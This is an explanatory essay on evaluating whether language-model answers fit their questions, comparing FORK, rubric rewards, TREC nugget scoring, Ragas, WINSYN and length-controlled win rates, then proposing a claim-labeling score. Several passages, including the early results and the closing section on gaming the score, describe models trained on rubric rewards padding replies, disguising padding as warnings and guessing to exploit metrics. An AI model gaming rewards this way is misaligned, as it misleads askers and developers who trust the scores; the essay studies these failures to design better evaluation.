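The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the reply over the original model's. The last column gives the win rate when the judge had different instructions. FORK's figures are for $\beta = 1$.

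| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average characters | Win rate | Win rate, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | | |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | not reported |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | not reported |
| Universal rubrics | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | not reported |
| Reweighting | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | not reported |
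| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| Direct necessity judgments | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% | 84.6% |
| Criteria written before training | 38.0% | 35.1% | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| Criteria written at each step | 36.8% | 39.3% | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the improvement as a rise from 10.6% to 68.0% on these prompts and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The lower figures are the win rates for OnlineRubrics. The ordinary rubric reward did even worse, at 3.1% and 7.1%.

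The model trained on the ordinary reward could pad its replies heavily. When someone asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it, the model answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then started again with more details on the same medicines. It did this several times. When asked to calculate the work done by a force, it got the right answer and then added a check based on a false statement about the force. The check implied that the answer should have been zero, but the model kept its original answer.

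FORK prevented most of the padding that rubric training would have added, but its replies were still 45% longer than the original model's. They were 2.6 times shorter than those from the ordinary reward and kept about three quarters of its gain in recall. GPT-5.4 rated FORK's replies less concise than the original ones, at 4.5 against 5.6 out of 7, but preferred them overall because they were more complete and safer.

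In science, where the ordinary reward lengthened replies much less, FORK's win rate was 61.5%, compared with 38.6%. On ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions, the win rates were 67.1% and 16.1%, but FORK lost about a third of the ordinary reward's gain in recall.

Adding a rule against padding to the checklist hardly helped. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because a single yes-or-no criterion takes off the same number of points whether a reply has one unneeded sentence or fifty. Giving more weight to criteria that check for something's absence didn't help much either, which suggests that their small weight isn't the whole problem. Many rubrics may have no criterion against padding to reweight.

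Holistic preference came close to FORK, with win rates of 65.4% here and 71.6% on HealthBench, and it is simpler because the grader makes one comparison instead of judging every sentence. The test favored it somewhat, because it measured wins against the original model, which is what holistic preference trains for. It also met fewer of the criteria. Still, its success agrees with NAVER's finding that an overall judgment produces less padding than adding up scores.

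### How far to trust the improvement

The ranking of the remedies depends heavily on how the judge is instructed. With criteria written before training, the win rate was 20.7% under one set of instructions and 88.6% under the other, where FORK's was 84.8%. FORK did well under both. But Ryu and colleagues left the ordinary reward and the other coverage-based methods out of the second test because they had done so badly in the first. Other results changed so much between the tests that these methods might have improved a good deal too.

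The main experiments also use only one small model from 2024. NAVER's results show that rubric training can lengthen the answers of a larger and much newer model, but its team didn't try FORK. A stronger model might learn to exploit FORK's precision score. For example, FORK counts units, not words, so a long sentence with one needed fact and a lot of padding could still count as necessary. In the variant with direct necessity judgments, the average reply grew from 4,312 characters to 5,775 when the researchers split replies at line breaks instead of sentences. Larger units may have allowed more padding.

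Necessity is also hard for graders to judge. Ryu and colleagues compared their training grader with the majority verdict of three leading models on 40 replies. The correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for necessity. They designed the credit system to get around this problem, and tested it by deleting units from those replies, starting with the ones it had marked as unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until about 40% of the units were gone, whereas it fell gradually from the start when direct necessity judgments guided the deletions. But recall here means coverage of the rubric, and the credits came from the same rubric, so the test doesn't show whether readers needed the deleted units.

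A rubric may list more than the asker wanted. Suppose the reply to Ada is "No, it closes at five. Tomorrow it's open until eight." FORK gives this a full 1.0, but gives the first sentence alone 0.92, because tomorrow's hours are on the checklist. If she is about to leave for the library, tomorrow's hours are padding. The rubrics in these experiments may well include items like this, because they were written by language models, which tend to cover more readings of a question than people do.

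A rubric can also leave out something the asker needs. Suppose the checklist for Ada's bus question has only one item, naming the right bus. "The number 12" gets 1.0 from both rewards. If the reply adds a second sentence warning that the library closes at five, the ordinary reward is still 1.0, but FORK's precision drops to 0.5 and its reward to 0.67. The ordinary reward doesn't discourage the warning, but FORK would train the model to leave it out.

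## How can an evaluator score whether an answer fits its question?

Under FORK, a reply to the bus question loses points for including the warning Ada needs if that warning isn't on the checklist. Anyone who scores answers has to decide which extra material to penalize. Researchers who evaluate search engines began working on this problem more than twenty years ago, and some scores now used for language models come from their work.

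### Nuggets and a length allowance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research teams test their systems on the same questions. In its early question-answering tests, a system could return a snippet of text with the answer somewhere inside. *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a stricter rule that required systems to return "nothing more or less than an answer".

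In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees lists four verdicts that human assessors could give to answers to short factual questions: incorrect, not supported, not exact and correct. "Not exact" meant that the reply contained the right answer plus something else, or only part of the right answer. Only correct replies counted, so if the answer was "Five", the reply "Five, and late books cost twenty pence a day" would have scored no better than "Seven". The rule is harsh but easy to apply when the answer is a name, a date or a number.

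A question like "Who is Colin Powell?" has no single exact string as its answer. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees tried another method on eight systems and 25 such questions. An assessor read all the replies and listed "information nuggets" about the subject, which are facts small enough that the assessor can decide whether a reply contains each one. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good reply must include. The rest, which later evaluations call "okay", are welcome but not necessary.

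Recall is the share of the vital nuggets that a reply includes. Recall isn't enough on its own, because a system could get full marks by returning every document it had. But precision requires counting everything in the reply, which assessors found unworkable. For example, it isn't obvious how many facts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".

Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget in the reply, vital or okay, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. If the reply's length $L$ is within its total allowance $A$, precision is 1. Otherwise it is

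$$P = 1 - \frac{L - A}{L} = \frac{A}{L}$$

An okay nugget adds to the allowance but not to recall, so including it has little effect on the score. The final score combines precision and recall with the same formula as FORK, where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. Voorhees set $\beta$ to 5 in the pilot, a value she calls arbitrary, and TREC used 3 in 2004.

Suppose Ada gets a page of 1,500 characters whose only nugget is the closing time. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.07. The page scores 0.65 with $\beta = 5$, 0.42 with $\beta = 3$ and 0.13 with $\beta = 1$, so whether it counts as a decent answer depends largely on $\beta$. The rankings in the pilot also depended on $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, the top system's definitions averaged 936 characters. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, a system that averaged 165 characters moved from fourth place to first.

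The allowance is also too generous to short replies. "No, it closes at five" uses fewer than 20 of its 100 characters, so the answerer could add the fine for late books and a remark about board games and still have perfect precision. But an answer that needs 300 characters to explain a single nugget clearly gets a precision of only 0.33.

Marking nuggets made assessors more consistent. Two assessors who scored each reply from 0 to 10 for content and organization interpreted organization differently and ranked the systems differently, but when they marked nuggets instead, their rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. Scores for individual replies were less stable. In 2004, 13 pairs of entries happened to contain identical replies to the open-ended questions, and in nine of those pairs the assessors gave different scores to identical replies on at least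 one question. In the worst pair, scores differed on 12 of 64 questions. The average scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.012, so the method is much better at comparing systems than at grading one answer.

### Nuggets counted by language models

Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used GPT-4o for this work. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and a language model writes an answer from them. GPT-4o read the relevant documents, drafted a list of nuggets and labeled each one vital or okay. It then decided whether an answer supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

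This score isn't adjusted for length, although each answer is limited to 400 words. Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge that it "needs to be balanced by the length of the answer", and longer answers did tend to score higher. But scores also varied a lot among answers of the same length, so a system could improve its score without writing more.

To check the scores, human assessors edited GPT-4o's draft lists and marked the answers from 45 systems to 21 questions themselves. The researchers then compared the rankings based on the human marks with those based on the original scores, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.78 for the ranking of systems, but averaged 0.52 for rankings of the answers to a single question.

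In one of their examples, the two methods gave the same answer very different scores. The question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. By GPT-4o's list and markings, the answer fully supported four of nine vital nuggets, or 44%. By the assessor's, it fully supported one of six, or 17%. Both lists included a vital nugget about rulers transporting captives to coastal slave forts. The answer mentioned transporting captives to the coast but not the forts, which GPT-4o accepted and the assessor didn't.

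One reason to score only recall is that systems and assessors may disagree about which nuggets are crucial. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) gives this as part of the reason a related TREC evaluation let reports include information outside the nugget list without penalty. Under this rule, an answer isn't penalized for a useful fact that the assessor overlooked, such as the warning in Ada's bus question, but it isn't penalized for padding either.

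Results from 2026 suggest that coverage and preference can diverge. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, entered seven systems that wrote reports of up to 1,024 words. Among reports on the same topic, length and coverage had an average correlation of 0.42 in one batch of topics, and 0.72 in another batch where a language model had written the nuggets. Human assessors compared reports from two of the systems side by side. These are the results for the first batch:

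| | Shorter reports | Longer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 805 words | 951 words |
| Nuggets fully covered | 82% | 89% |
| Topics on which assessors favored them | 13 of 17 | at most 4 of 17 |

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the assessors disliked padding. The difference in length between the two reports on a topic didn't predict how strongly the assessors preferred one of them. The shorter reports were also easier to read on every topic, and the two systems used different models. In the second batch, assessors wrote their own nugget lists before comparing reports, and they leaned towards the longer ones, though not significantly. Writing a list may make people pay more attention to coverage, but the change in topics could also explain the shift.

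### Similarity to the question

Nugget lists take time to prepare, so some evaluators use scores that need only the question and the reply. The simplest score compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

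A reply can be similar to a question without answering it. The paragraph on how libraries set their hours shares its topic and many of its words with Ada's question, so it would probably score high on similarity. "Today the library closes at today's closing time" might score even higher, though it gives no actual time.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether models explain their reasoning after being told to give only an answer. They measured how similar any extra text was to the question. Since a paraphrase of the question can get a high similarity score, they also had a language model sort the extra text into five categories, which separated paraphrases and relevant facts from actual reasoning. Five people who labeled the text agreed with the model on whether it contained reasoning 98.8% of the time on average. The study didn't score answers, but its method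 would suit an evaluator who does, because it labels what the text does instead of relying on similarity.

Ragas, a software library for testing RAG systems, uses similarity less directly. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, have a language model read the reply and write $n$ questions that it could be answering. They then average the similarity between each of these questions $q_i$ and the real question $q$:

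$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, q_i)$$

If a reply fits its question, a reader who sees only the reply should be able to guess the question. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the software writes three questions from the reply by default. In one of its examples, someone asks when the first Super Bowl was, and a reply that gives the date in a full sentence scores 0.917.

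By design, the score does not measure whether the reply is true. "It closes at five" and "It closes at seven" would both lead to the question "When does it close?", so they should score about the same. The empty reply about "today's closing time" also leads to that question, but the software may catch it by flagging it as noncommittal. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the Ragas method, sets the score to 0 if every generated question has that flag.

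Ada's bus question causes the opposite problem. A model given the reply "The number 12, but the library closes at five today" might write one question about buses and two about closing times. The average similarity would fall, so the warning would lower the reply's score just as padding would.

Es and colleagues intended the Ragas score to penalize both incomplete and redundant answers, but they tested it only on incomplete ones. They had ChatGPT answer 50 questions twice, once normally and once "in an incomplete manner". Human annotators preferred the higher-scoring answer in 78% of pairs, compared with 52% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. *ARES* (2023), a rival system with specially trained judge models, was 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Ragas on answer relevance. Ragas is still influential, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it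 with the same claim that it penalizes redundant information.

### The share of relevant statements

A language model can now list everything a reply states, which TREC's assessors found unworkable. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score answers to questions about a simulated company's emails. GPT-5.4 splits each answer into statements and marks each one as relevant or superfluous. The relevance score is the share of statements marked relevant. A statement is superfluous if the asker doesn't need it, even if it is true, but the judge accepts brief framing.

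This comes closer to measuring padding than any of the scores above. On its own it rewards saying little, and the instructions count an empty reply or "I don't know" as fully relevant. Sutradhar and colleagues therefore also score completeness, the share of the reference answer's points that the reply covers, and soundness, the share of its statements that aren't incorrect. They combine these with scores for faithfulness to the emails and for readability:

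$$\text{final} = 0.30\,\text{comp.} + 0.30\,\text{sound.} + 0.15\,\text{relev.} + 0.15\,\text{faith.} + 0.10\,\text{read.}$$

They tested two systems, ReAct and Onyx. On questions that needed short answers, the final scores were almost identical:

| System | Completeness | Relevance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.665 | 0.571 | 0.765 |
| Onyx | 0.601 | 0.680 | 0.766 |

ReAct covered more of the reference answers than Onyx but also padded more. Someone in a hurry might strongly prefer Onyx, but would find no reason for that preference in the final score.

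Padding can even raise the combined score. Suppose a reply makes two relevant statements, one true and backed by the emails, the other false and unsupported. Soundness and faithfulness are both 0.5, and relevance is 1. Adding eight true but superfluous statements from the emails raises soundness and faithfulness to 0.9, because only one of the ten statements is now false and unsupported, and lowers relevance to 0.2. The increases add 0.18 to the final score and the decrease subtracts 0.12. If completeness and readability stay the same, the score rises by 0.06, even though the reply still contains the false statement and gives the asker more to read.

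### Win rates with the effect of length removed

AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, takes another approach. A language model compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline model, and the benchmark reports how often the tested model wins. Because the judge tends to favor longer replies, AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate. It comes from a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the strength of the tested model ($m$), the difference in length ($d$) and the difficulty of the prompt ($h$). In simplified form,

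$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m + g d + h)}}$$

where $g$ is the estimated effect of length. The evaluator then recalculates the win rate with $d$ set to 0, as if every pair of replies were equally long. In the earlier example, where padding raised a reply's chance of winning to 65%, this brings it back to 50%.

The correction makes it harder for a developer to climb the rankings by making replies longer. But it doesn't account for why longer replies won, so if a model's long replies did better because they warned people like Ada about closing times, it may remove that advantage too. Attempts to take length out of reward models had the same problem. A length-controlled win rate also describes a model's replies as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular reply to Ada contains padding.

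### What the judge is told to overlook

Many evaluators ask a language model to rate relevance, and the rating depends heavily on how they word the request. Some scales are lenient about surplus material. The scale in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) gives 5 for relevance to a reply that answers the question "directly and precisely", and still gives 4 to one with "minor tangential content". On this scale, a few sentences on fines would lower the score of a reply to Ada by one point at most.

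Other instructions remove the penalty. The relevance judge in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares two replies and must ignore length unless the prompt specifies one. If both replies fully satisfy the prompt, the judge calls a tie, so the page on hours and fines should tie with "It closes at five". The judge in *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) passes a reply if it contains relevant core information. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses nearly the same wording as MT-Bench, which requires the judge to consider the level of detail and ignore length.

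These instructions may suit their purposes, since a researcher studying writing style, for example, may want to measure relevance separately from length. But a high relevance score from such a judge isn't evidence that a reply had no padding.

The result can also depend on which model is the judge and on the order of the replies. When Zendel and colleagues compared one of their systems with a baseline on the same 20 topics, the system's win rate was 17.5% with one version of GPT-5.6 as the judge and 45% with another. When they compared two of their own systems, one won 38% of the decided comparisons when its report came first and 77% when it came second.

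### Labeling each claim

The procedure below combines the useful parts of each of these methods with the definitions of answers and purposes from earlier sections. It is a new proposal and still needs testing.

1. Write down the question and the asker's likely purpose before reading the reply. List the facts that the asker needs.
2. Split the reply into separate claims and check whether each is true.
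3. Give each claim one of five labels: it settles the question, serves the purpose, corrects a false assumption, points to a wrong answer, or is padding.
4. Report four results separately: whether the reply settles the question, its precision, its recall, and the position of the first claim that settles the question.

Precision is the share of claims with one of the first three labels. Recall is the share of the needed facts that the reply includes. A false claim can't get any of the first three labels, and a claim that repeats an earlier one counts as padding. The label "Points to a wrong answer" also applies to true statements that mislead, such as "It's usually open until eight on Thursdays" on a Thursday when the library closes at five.

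Suppose Ada asks, "When does the library close today?" The evaluator assumes that she wants to return a book after work, and lists two facts she needs: the closing time and the night returns box, which she can use if she arrives late. She gets this reply:

| | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library opened in 1911 | padding |
| 2 | It lends board games as well as books | padding |
| 3 | It closes at five today | settles the question |
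| 4 | Late books cost twenty pence a day | padding |
| 5 | There is a night returns box by the door | serves the purpose |
| 6 | The reading room has a new carpet | padding |

The reply includes both needed facts, so recall is 1. Two of its six claims are useful, so precision is 0.33. F1, which weights precision and recall equally, is 0.5. Here is how that reply compares with four shorter ones:

| Reply | Settles the question? | Recall | Precision | F1 | First settling claim |
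|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six claims | yes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | third |
| Claims 3 and 5 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | first |
| Claim 3 only | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | first |
| Claim 5 only | no | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | none |
| "It closes at seven" and claim 5 | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | none |

The evaluator should keep the results separate because replies that differ in important ways can get the same F1 score. In the F1 column, the padded reply and the one with the wrong closing time both score 0.5, although only the second would mislead Ada. The closing time alone and the returns box alone both score 0.67. The returns box would solve Ada's problem, but it wouldn't help someone who asked the same question because they wanted to study.

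Some replies, such as "They are short-staffed today", only hint at an answer. An evaluator can score these with the Bayes-factor measure of how far a reply changes the asker's beliefs, rather than with a yes or no. If nothing in the reply is relevant to the question, the evaluator can use the labels for politicians' evasions to record what the speaker did instead of answering.

### Where the labels are uncertain

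The fine for late books is a borderline case because it could help Ada decide whether to wait until tomorrow. One evaluator might count it as serving her purpose, which would raise precision to 0.5. Another might treat it like an okay nugget and leave it out of the count, for a precision of 0.4. Evaluators should settle such cases before comparing models, since otherwise two models might score differently only because their raters treated these cases differently.

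Precision also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the reply into claims. Claim 5 could be split into three: there is a returns box, it's by the door, and people can use it at night. The reply would then have eight claims, four of them useful, and its precision would rise to 0.5 even though its wording is the same. The evaluator should therefore split all the replies in a comparison by the same method.

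The asker's purpose is the hardest part to specify. When people ask a question for several reasons, the evaluator can score the reply once for each purpose and average the scores, weighted by how common each purpose is. Suppose half of the people who ask when the library closes want to study there and don't need to know about the returns box. A reply that gives the closing time and mentions the returns box then has a precision of 0.5 for them and 1 for the other half, or 0.75 on average. No single reply can be perfect for both groups unless both need only the closing time.

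### Checking that the score measures fit

Before relying on a score like this, an evaluator can change the question or the reply and check whether the score changes as it should.

An evaluator can test a score by keeping the reply and changing the question. If Ada had asked, "Does the library lend anything besides books?", the second claim would answer her and the closing time would probably be padding. Precision should then fall to about 0.17, or one claim in six. If the score hardly changes, it probably reflects the topic or the quality of the writing.

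Another test, which Es and colleagues didn't run, is to add true but unneeded claims to a good reply. Expanding the two-claim reply to six claims should lower precision and leave recall unchanged. A score based only on nugget recall would stay the same, and the arithmetic above shows that WinSyn's final score can rise.

The evaluator can also delete the part of the reply that answers the question and keep the rest. Without its third claim, the six-claim reply no longer answers the question. Its recall falls from 1 to 0.5 and its precision from 0.33 to 0.2. Its similarity to the question might barely change, since every remaining sentence is about the library. This check matters most for language-model judges, because the remaining text is as fluent as before.

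Two or more people should also label a sample of replies independently, and the evaluator should report their agreement for each label. Raters may agree almost perfectly about which claim settles the question but much less about which claims serve the purpose. In the tests of FORK, graders found it harder to judge whether a sentence was necessary than whether it was correct. An overall rating would hide such differences. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026), two people used a five-point scale to rate answers to 96 questions about a telecom company's internal documents, and their ratings had a 0.85 correlation. But a factual answer got a 4 either for lacking useful information or for including too much unimportant information, so the raters could give the same score for different faults.

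Brabant also explains why a high correlation with human ratings isn't enough. A score that measured only how easy the question is, regardless of the reply, would correlate with people's ratings because easy questions tend to get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. Something like this may have happened in his data, where a score designed to judge the documents a system had found correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the answers. Brabant tested only one system, so he couldn't separate the effect of the question from that of the answer. He recommends including at least two systems, so that the evaluator can check whether the score and the raters favor the same reply to the same question.

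Finally, an evaluator can look at what real askers did next. TREC's assessors stand in for users and don't need the answers themselves. Someone who wanted to know when the library closes might ask again, ring the library, or arrive before closing time. The Reddit study of misunderstood questions used askers' replies, which showed whether an answer had missed the point. Such evidence is easy to misread. A person who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up, and someone misled by "It closes at seven" has no reason to complain until they arrive and find the library closed. It would therefore be better to ask people later whether they managed to do what they wanted.

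### How a model could game the score

A score that works well for evaluation may work less well as a training reward, because the model will learn to exploit its gaps. FORK has one of the same gaps. If the evaluator writes down only that Ada wants to catch a bus, the rater may label the warning about closing time as padding, and training would then teach the model to leave the warning out.

If the evaluator lists the closing time as a needed fact, leaving it out halves recall instead. This works only for warnings that someone thought of in advance. For the others, a second rater who hasn't seen the list could mark any claim that might change what a reasonable asker does, and the evaluator would leave those claims out of the precision count. But a model could then avoid the penalty for padding by phrasing it as warnings. Something similar happened in the rubric training on medical questions,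 where scores rose most on the criteria for safety disclaimers.

A model could also learn to guess, because "I don't know" earns no points for settling the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the model has no idea which of four closing times is right, a confident guess earns 0.25 points on average. To discourage guessing, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be more than a third of a point, because the model will be wrong three times as often as it is right. The evaluator can apply this penalty using the label for claims that point to a wrong answer, provided that the evaluator knows the real closing time.

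The evaluator splits replies by claim instead of by sentence, so hiding padding in long sentences should be harder than under FORK. But a model might still write sentences that are hard to split into claims.

A developer who trains on the score should therefore keep at least one check out of training, preferably the one based on what askers did next. If the score keeps rising while more people repeat their question or arrive after closing time, the model has probably learned to match the labels instead of helping the people asking.
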